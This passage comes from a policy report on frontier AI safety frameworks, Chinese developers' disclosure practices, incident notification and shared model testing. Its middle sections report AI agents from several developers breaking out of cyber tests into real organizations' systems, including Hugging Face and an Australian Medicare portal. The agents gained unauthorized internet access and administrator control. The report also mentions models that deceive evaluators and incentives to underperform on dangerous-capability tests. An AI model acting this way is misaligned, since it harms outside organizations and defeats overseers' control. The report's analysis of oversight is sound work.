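Meta took up several of the leaders' practices in those months. In April 2026 it published a new framework covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. It tested its Muse Spark model against the framework and could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. That put Muse Spark at the "high risk" threshold. Meta added safeguards, judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and released the model. This is roughly how a framework is meant to work, although Meta judged its own safeguards. Meta also answered the survey, which it had not done for the winter edition.

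Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to advanced AI risks had changed after a reshuffle of its leadership. They still criticized its undisclosed thresholds, its board's lack of any stated power over releases, and its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Meta climbed to fourth in the ranking, but it would have finished there even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the scores of every company near it fell.

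xAI had once been more open with the institute than some established developers. The answers to the mid-2025 survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published came from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu; Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in the winter edition. In 2026 xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began. It had not updated its framework since August 2025. Its model card for Grok 4.1 reported tests of biological, chemical and cyber abilities but did not assign the model a level of risk. The card covers these tests in about two pages, while Meta's report on Muse Spark spends about 35 pages on the same risks. Length is no proof of quality, but two pages leave outsiders little to examine.

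xAI's silence probably explains part of its fall in grades. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers. The summer edition lists it as still in progress. xAI may have done less by then, or the institute may have had less evidence. The company's grades fell furthest in governance and information sharing, where a company's own account matters most.

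xAI is ahead of most of its rivals in publishing many of its system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a chatbot. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish none. xAI began doing so after two incidents in 2025, when unauthorized changes to the prompts led Grok to censor political material and to make racially charged statements. The public embarrassment gave xAI a specific reason to adopt the practice, whereas a general duty to test for remote dangers gives a company no similarly specific reason to act until something goes wrong.

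### Time at the frontier

Of the five entrants that appear in both editions, only Meta scored higher in the second. If companies learned the group's practices simply by staying in it, entrants' scores should have risen. The average for the five fell from 1.08 to 0.84, while the average for the three established developers fell only from 2.35 to 2.32, so the gap between the two groups widened from 1.28 points to 1.48.

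The two editions are not perfectly comparable. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven. If the reviewers had become stricter about everything, the leaders' scores would have fallen too, but if they had become stricter only about missing documents, mainly the entrants would have lost points. The index also grades each company's current flagship model, so a company that documents one model well and the next one badly loses points. Seven months is a short time in which to look for learning.

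Comparing companies doesn't support the idea either. Anthropic is much younger than Google or Meta but scores higher than both. The top three companies wrote the first safety frameworks, and the index measures every company against practices those three helped define, which accounts for some of their lead.

Whether a company signed commitments is an equally poor guide to its score. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code but came last, with less than half the score of Alibaba, which signed neither. Meta declined to sign the EU code, yet of the eight companies in both editions, it was the only one whose score rose.

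### What Chinese developers publish

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance outside China was also patchy.

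The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of dangerous capabilities for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Zhipu told the institute that it had released the same version of GLM-5 that it had tested for safety, but gave no details of the tests. It did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic used CyberGym to help assess cyber risk in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Zhipu presented its result as an ordinary benchmark score. Zhipu therefore had a relevant measurement but no public rule about what it must do if a model scores high.

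SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, did a wider count, covering 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch day. The 3.6% figure understates disclosure for the most important models. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the count included 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not credit a flagship's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published results only for the flagship would get credit for one release in ten. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank companies by these percentages or treat a missing result as proof that nobody ran a test.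 It gave no comparable figure for American companies.

Another of its findings, which doesn't depend on how one counts versions, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The nine companies included Moonshot and MiniMax, which the Future of Life Institute did not assess.

Some testing does take place out of public view. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber ability without publishing the results. CAICT, a state research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and rated two of them high risk. But it anonymized most of its results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*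 notes. Customers and rivals can't disapprove of a company they can't identify, so anonymized results do little to build a norm among developers.

### A different norm or a weaker one?

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organized by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models for safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Singer found the wording very close to that of the Seoul commitments. A revised version in July 2025 called for closer scrutiny of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was missing from this second round, so it may be bound only by the earlier text.

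The law demands more than the pledge, but it covers different things. Zhang and colleagues explain that since August 2023 companies have had to register any public-facing generative model that could sway public opinion, and to pass a security assessment before releasing it. They must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard lists 31 categories of risk to test for. The standard is nominally voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute notes that regulators use it to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. Companies that break those rules can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores and loss of a licence. California's law does not require developers to pass a regulator's assessment before every release.

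The binding rules barely address catastrophic risk. The institute found no national rule or standard that explicitly covers the dangers Western frameworks focus on, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses both, but it is guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, thought the 2025 version might preview future standards and possibly regulations. The September 2026 version goes further in describing models that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities, but SemiAnalysis says it still imposes no duties linked to a model's capabilities. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI risk monitoring but created no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

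Chinese developers follow different rules on content and users' rights, and in some ways stricter ones. Because the state enforces those rules, compliance is little evidence of what the companies expect of one another. On catastrophic risk, the companies have made promises much like those made at Seoul but have published less evidence that they keep them, so the norm is weaker. The institute cautions that an American company is not obviously more likely to honour its voluntary commitments than a Chinese company is to follow draft laws and standards not yet in force.

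Chinese companies are also not entirely free to publish what they like. Zhipu set up a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said it listed only those already public. It later took the ledger down and said future findings would appear in state databases instead. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, takes this as a sign that even companies willing to disclose need the government's consent.

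Conduct changed noticeably in the second half of 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organizations about vulnerabilities before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. These companies treated a dangerous capability as a reason to change a release, which is the central idea of a safety framework. But none of this required them to publish a threshold, so outsiders cannot predict what they will do with the next model or tell whether they have kept to a rule.

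### Amazon and Mistral

Amazon and Mistral, both entrants from outside China, have behaved very differently. Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and thanked METR in it for comments on the draft. The framework sets critical thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Amazon then reported on its Nova Premier model under the framework, and in January 2026 *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) did the same for a second model. Amazon employees wrote that report, so it is a self-assessment, but reporting on a second model is a better sign of a working practice than publishing a framework. The Nova reports are not evidence of how Amazon handled Ergo, which came out eleven months after the second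 report.

The institute also found no dangerous-capability tests for Mistral's Large 3 model. (Large 4 came out after the index's cut-off.) The lack of a framework is surprising because Mistral signed the EU code. Zhang and colleagues explain that the code commits companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to draw up a safety and security framework before putting those models on the market. Mistral may have a framework that it keeps private, or it may consider its models outside that category, but either way its customers and competitors have no framework to examine.

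### Staff, pressure or disagreement

A shortage of safety staff is the most charitable explanation for low uptake. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes specialists, and a company trying to catch up may have hired few of them. This explanation fits xAI, where the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but it fits Alibaba poorly. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has safety staff in both its Qwen model team and a separate security team, yet it has no framework.

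Writing a framework also takes far fewer people than carrying one out. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group, published a model framework for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt development or release, and it recommends particular tests for biological risks. Almost a year later, none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published any framework. Lack of staff may explain why an entrant's tests are limited, but it is a poor explanation for not publishing a framework.

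Pressure fits the pattern better. All five companies in the index with frameworks are American, and so is Amazon. They face California's law, American customers and rivals' researchers who complain in public. xAI published its final framework in August 2025, a month after researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had criticized it over Grok 4. Laws alone can't explain the pattern, since xAI and Meta both had frameworks before California passed its law that September, and Naver, G42 and Cohere published theirs from outside the United States. A law also doesn't guarantee much effort. California's took effect in January 2026, and by June xAI had not revised its framework.

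Events in China in late 2026 are better evidence. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Within weeks, companies were releasing models with weaker offensive abilities. They could hardly have responded so fast if they had lacked the staff or seen no danger. The proposal also gave them a commercial motive, because a model less useful for attacks would be easier to sell abroad. But Zhipu had taken its precautions in August, before the proposal, so the proposal cannot explain all the precautions.

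People who move between companies may be part of the explanation. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. In November he said that the cyber ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach a threshold where they could do real harm. This closely matches the reasoning in OpenAI's framework, and may be an example of DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure. One executive's remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that practices could reach Chinese companies through hiring, without a treaty or a summit.

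Mistral is the clearest case of disagreement about the risk. According to the institute, its leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI. Disagreement doesn't describe Zhipu, which has published no framework even though its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Chinese policymakers mostly treat AI as something the state can govern. A company that shares this view may believe the danger is real and still think the government should set the limits. The index's reviewers called such deference "complete passivity", but it is a coherent position in a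 country where the government decides which models may be released.

Entrants may also object to who is making the rules. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development in September 2026, *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The newspaper reflects Beijing's views more than those of Zhipu or Moonshot, and it had political reasons to attack the plan. But any newcomer could reasonably make the same complaint. Disapproval from established developers influences an entrant only if it wants their good opinion, which is less likely if it suspects that their rules are meant to keep it behind.

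## Whom do developers notify, about what, and how soon?

A developer may have reason to notify a government before it releases a model, and to notify a government and whoever was harmed after an incident. It may also have reason to notify other developers. A company can give one of these notices promptly and withhold another, because each carries different risks for it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine major models before release. In 2026 a presidential order set up a voluntary framework for such access, and the government used export controls against finished models. In the same year AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) from at least four developers got into real organizations' computer systems without permission.

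### Governments before a release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early access to AI models. According to Cyprus Mail, it set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government their "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

Raschka estimates that Moonshot's best model was 93 days behind the closed frontier in December. A leading developer that did nothing but wait for 30 days would therefore lose about a third of its lead over Moonshot, though it could run its own tests during that time.

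On 12 June the government used a much stronger power, issuing an export-control order on national security grounds that covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic abruptly disabled both for all users, including those in the United States. The government lifted the restrictions at the start of July after Anthropic had added safeguards, although Mythos remained limited to some trusted American organizations.

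OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 next, in late June. After requests from the government, it gave access only to a small group of vetted partners and passed their details to the authorities. OpenAI launched the model publicly in early July. According to Axios, the administration had approved the launch after more testing and several meetings with the company.

Whether a practice is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. No refusal has become public, and the reported reason for the order against Anthropic was national security, not a failure to share its models. But after 12 June every American developer knew that the government could take a finished model off the market almost overnight, and a request from officials with that power is hard to decline. In the critical-share model, that power acts as a penalty for deviating, even if no rule mentions one. Lawfare's *The Many Open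 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but calls the result a licensing system in practice. That description fits GPT-5.6 well if the administration did approve its launch. It is less certain to fit every developer, since Cyprus Mail mentions no similar hold on Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI made public in the same week.

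The distinction affects how long the practice is likely to last. A company that shares its models because it fears an export-control order may stop once a new administration loses interest, whereas one that expects its rivals to share theirs, and to think badly of it if it doesn't, has a reason to continue. Companies can form that expectation only if they can see who takes part. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not disclose details of the framework, so a newcomer cannot easily find out what the established developers do. The distinction matters little in China, because public-facing models there have needed a security assessment before release since 2023.

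### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems during an internal OpenAI test of the agents' cyber abilities. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but not whose model the system used.

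OpenAI later published a technical report with its own timeline. On 17 July, after learning of the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual internal activity, but staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

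Hugging Face learned who was responsible nine days after the intrusion began, but only one day after OpenAI's alert. OpenAI deserves credit for the short gap after the alert, but most of the nine-day delay reflects how poorly it was monitoring its own tests.

OpenAI concedes that some of the signals it saw could have triggered an earlier response. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent get onto the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of test that later reached Hugging Face, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

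OpenAI did quickly notify JFrog, the company that made the server's software, reporting the flaw on 6 July, the day after finding the damage. Security staff have argued about how to report software flaws since the 1990s, and everyone involved would have known whom to tell and roughly what to say. They had no comparable routine for agents that behaved in ways nobody had asked for, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of what the agents had been doing.

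The agents had also used accounts on other services. By 28 July, OpenAI had found four such accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, and a few more from other tests. It said it would continue to notify the owners of those services directly.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began a review of its own records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement. The review covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by Friday it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. On Monday 27 July it notified the three organizations and Irregular, the outside firm in whose test environment the incidents had happened. When it published its account on 30 July, it had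 reached two of the organizations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic sent notices three days after it found the incidents, and a weekend fell in between. But the earliest incident dated from April, so at least 88 days had passed before the organization involved could have heard about it.

A fourth incident, in January 2026, went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which it came across while gathering material for METR. It disclosed the incident in September and said it had notified all the affected parties. It also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

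The usual argument against early notice is that first accounts are often wrong, and Anthropic's two accounts illustrate this. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims. It said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

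This is a good reason to delay an explanation but not a notice. The affected organizations needed to know that someone had been inside their systems and what to secure. Anthropic knew enough to tell them on 24 July. It later changed its mind about why the models acted as they did, but that would not have changed what the organizations had to do.

Outside testing makes it less obvious who should give notice. Irregular had built the environment for Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic sent the notices. In another case, the tester made the report. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a developer and a tester have not agreed in advance who will contact an injured third party, each may assume that the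 other has done it.

Less is known about Google and Meta. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Google's Gemini gained access to three real companies' systems during tests in May, and that Google was at least the fourth large developer, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to admit to such an incident in 2026. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). It is unclear when either developer told the affected companies. The public learned of Google's case about four months after it happened.

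### The Australian health portal

OpenAI handled its notice to the Australian government badly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

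The email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. It described a "security vulnerability", said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. Services Australia did not see it for almost 36 hours. The agency then spent several days confirming the flaw. It told Australia's cyber security agency on 15 September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach the following weekend and announced it on 24 September.

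Albanese said that OpenAI had taken far too long and objected to the way it had given notice. His government later called the disclosure inadequate. But part of the delay was the government's own, since his office and the senior cyber security officials did not know until nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had failed to detect the breach in June.

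OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was more candid at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, saying that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They had, in effect, applied the norm for reporting software flaws, which had worked well with JFrog. That norm suits a researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product. But in this case OpenAI's own agent had exploited the flaw, and the government reasonably expected to hear from someone senior.

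Information about the breach also spread slowly inside OpenAI. Sam Altman did not mention it when he met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September. Kwon told the hearing that Altman had not known about the breach then, although others in the company had.

At the same hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their own discretion and said they would welcome a law. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* quotes Kwon as saying OpenAI had been trying "to come up with a standard to apply". This is strong evidence that no norm for notifying the victims of an AI agent existed in the summer of 2026. A company that breaks an existing norm usually knows what others expected, but OpenAI had to invent a procedure while the incident was still open and learned what the Australian government expected by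 failing to meet it.

### Are the delays shrinking?

The table lists the cases by date of intrusion. It shows how long each affected party waited in total and how long it waited after the developer learned of the intrusion.

| Case | Intrusion | Developer knew | Affected party notified | Days from intrusion | Days from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 182 to 251 | 39 at most |
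| Anthropic, earliest of first three | April | 24 July | From 27 July | At least 88 | At least 3 |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 | At least 29 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Alert on 19 July | 20 July | 9 | 1 |
| Meta, one company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
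| OpenAI, New South Wales | About 1 October | Within 2 days | Within 2 days | 2 at most | 2 at most |

Kwon said in his evidence that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

Among cases with a known date, the total delay falls with each row of the table, from half a year or more to two days. Some of this trend would appear even if developers had learned nothing. An intrusion from January could go unnoticed for many months and still be in the table, while one from late September could be there only if someone found it quickly. If an agent broke into a company in October and nobody has noticed, the case is missing, and it will add a long delay to the table when it surfaces. The older cases also came to light together, because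 OpenAI and Anthropic went back through their records after July.

The time from discovery to notice is a better guide to conduct, and it has not fallen steadily. In July, OpenAI took one day and Anthropic took three. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to give notice about the Medicare portal, even though the Hugging Face affair was recent, and two days in the autumn. The difference may be partly because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent, whereas nobody in Canberra was looking. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the organizations Anthropic contacted after three days in July had not noticed anything either.

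OpenAI has changed its stated rule. Kwon told the hearing that the company would now notify an affected party even before it fully understood what had happened. In its technical report, OpenAI also promises a procedure that sets out who decides on such notices, but it refers to notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves it some discretion. A single fast notice, sent while parliament was investigating the slow one, is weak evidence that OpenAI will keep following the new rule.

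Faster notice after discovery would also have removed only part of the delay. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. For Anthropic's earliest case in the first group, nearly all of the delay came before discovery. Better monitoring would have helped these organizations more than a stricter notification deadline.

### Governments after an incident

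Legal deadlines mostly start when a developer discovers an incident, and they concern what it must tell a government. California gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They can add details later, so they have less reason to wait until the facts are clear.

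OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal would have missed all of these limits. The Hugging Face notice would have met them all, and Anthropic's July notices would have met the Californian and European limits and come very close to New York's. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the incidents don't fit the laws well. Most of what California counts as a critical safety incident involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none of the 2026 intrusions is known to have caused any of these. The Straits Times reported in October that the United States still had no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it.

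A bill in Congress has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion happened during a structured test. The draft is dated 13 July, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

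Even a wider duty to report to a government would not by itself help a private victim, because an official in Sacramento who hears of an intrusion within 15 days might not tell the victim. In the Australian case the government was the victim, so notice to the government was also notice to the victim, which probably helps explain why the political response was so quick.

The government responded on 10 November, saying it would legislate to make frontier AI companies report incidents, with a new regulator and significant penalties. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that it plans to introduce the law in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, notes that companies would have to notify the government "rapidly", but that the proposal sets no deadline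 and does not define an incident or a frontier AI company.

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach, some of which go further than the laws elsewhere. The review asked the government to consider making it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour, as well as cyber incidents caused by agents, within set time limits. It also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses. A compulsory reporting rule might have required OpenAI to report near misses in May or June, when its agents were getting out onto the internet, weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

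The review's recommendations also partly conflict. A company that reports an intrusion may be handing over evidence against itself, and the review recommends that the government consider changing the criminal law for cases of serious misconduct. Suppose, for illustration, that reporting an intrusion does a company 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and legal trouble, and that hiding it does 5 units of harm if the truth comes out. The company then does better to hide the intrusion unless the chance of exposure is above 20%. If tougher criminal law raises the harm from reporting to 2 units and the harm from exposure stays the same, that threshold rises to 40%. The real chance may well be low for an intrusion that the victim has not noticed.

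A penalty for silence changes this calculation by making the consequences of exposure worse, and independent evaluation of models, which the government also proposes, would make exposure more likely. Limited-use protections restrict how the authorities can use a company's own report against it, so the company risks less by being honest. A parliamentary committee had recommended extending these protections to frontier AI companies. The November announcement did not mention them, although the government did accept the review's advice to explore something similar. Without them, the new law could make companies slower to volunteer information it does not clearly require.

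Anthropic's conduct in July suggests that companies do not always reason this way. It reported intrusions that two of the victims had missed, though it had no general legal duty to do so. It also had something to gain, since OpenAI had just received the worst of the publicity and a company that came forward unprompted could expect some credit. Anthropic made a point of saying that it had found its incidents through a proactive review.

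### Other developers

In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that serves as a channel for developers to inform each other. Its best-documented recent use concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, but they object when a competitor does so without permission, because the competitor gets a similar model much more cheaply and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect unauthorized distillation. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

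Rivals had good reason to agree to warn each other about suspicious patterns of requests before they agreed on much else. A company that gives such a warning reveals little about its own products, and it wants the same warnings in return. Cybersecurity companies have long shared information about attacks for the same reason. Telling rivals about a failure in one's own tests is harder, because they can use the information to win customers and the benefit goes mainly to them.

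Even on distillation, the companies still share only limited information. According to people familiar with the matter, they are unsure how much US competition law allows them to tell each other and want clearer guidance. The Trump administration has been sympathetic, and its 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre, partly for this purpose.

On the membership that Wang and colleagues described in 2025, the Forum includes five of the fifteen frontier developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), as well as Microsoft. The ten frontier developers outside it are SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines Lab, Mistral and all seven of the Chinese companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of the Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude illicitly. Some of the information members share is therefore about companies that might otherwise be candidates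 to join. This may strengthen the members' habit of keeping each other informed, but a newcomer like Moonshot is excluded from the exchange and has some reason to resent it.

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, the most consequential warning of 2026, did not go through the Forum. Anthropic says that it searched its own records in response, and it urged other developers to do the same. It also commended OpenAI for publishing. Public praise from a direct competitor is unusual, and a norm of disclosure depends on such rewards, though Anthropic also listed how its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. Within about two months, Meta and Google had admitted to intrusions as well.

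Publication has an advantage over a members' channel because developers in Hangzhou and Paris could read OpenAI's account on the same day as those in San Francisco. But a company cannot publish details of a flaw that others have yet to fix, and it may hesitate to publish anything a court could use against it. A private channel would work better for such warnings, though one that reaches only five of the fifteen frontier developers would leave the rest uninformed unless the members pass the warning on or the planned standards body builds a wider channel.

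## How are shared tests agreed, and who is included?

Developers can warn one another about a dangerous behaviour without agreeing on how to measure it, but they need a common measurement to find out whose model is more dangerous. By December 2026 they had agreed on only a few parts of such a measurement.

### What two results must have in common

An outsider can compare two companies' results only if five things match: the threat, the set of tasks, the effort to draw out the model's ability, the pass mark and the report format.

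"Cyber risk" can mean finding a flaw in a program or carrying an attack all the way through a corporate network, and a model may be much better at one than the other. Companies that agree on which threat to test can still choose different tasks. Zhipu and Anthropic each reported a score on CyberGym, so they tested the same threat with the same tasks.

It is harder for companies to match how much effort they put into a test. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A company that allows one attempt would report a 20% success rate, while one that allows ten and counts any success would report 89%. The score also depends on the tools the model can use, the time it gets and whether the tester switches off its safeguards.

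Companies work for high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but a low score on a dangerous-capability test makes a release easier, so a company gains by trying less hard. If developers adopt the same tasks without agreeing on how hard to try, the least diligent company may look the safest.

Even identical scores can lead to different decisions. If two models both score 45%, a company with a threshold of 40% has to add safeguards, but a company with a threshold of 50% does not. The report also has to include the number of tasks, because on 50 tasks a gap between 60% and 70% could easily be chance.

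Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of AI assessments yet. Tests go out of date, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may not apply to a model that the developer has since changed.

### From a swap of models to government testing

OpenAI and Anthropic tried the simplest form of shared testing in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

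Which company did better on that last test depends on the scoring. In an invented example with 100 questions, a cautious model declines 70, gets 20 right and 10 wrong, while a bold one declines 10, gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The bold model wins if only right answers count. If each mistake loses a point, both score 10, and if it loses two, the cautious model wins by 30. OpenAI said at the time that the two companies were not aiming for exact comparisons, since each knew its own models far better than the other's. The exchange was more useful for finding problems that a company had missed in its own models.

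A government institute can produce more comparable results, because the same staff can apply the same tasks and effort to several companies' models. The US institute that signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported in May that leading models already went through voluntary testing there. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

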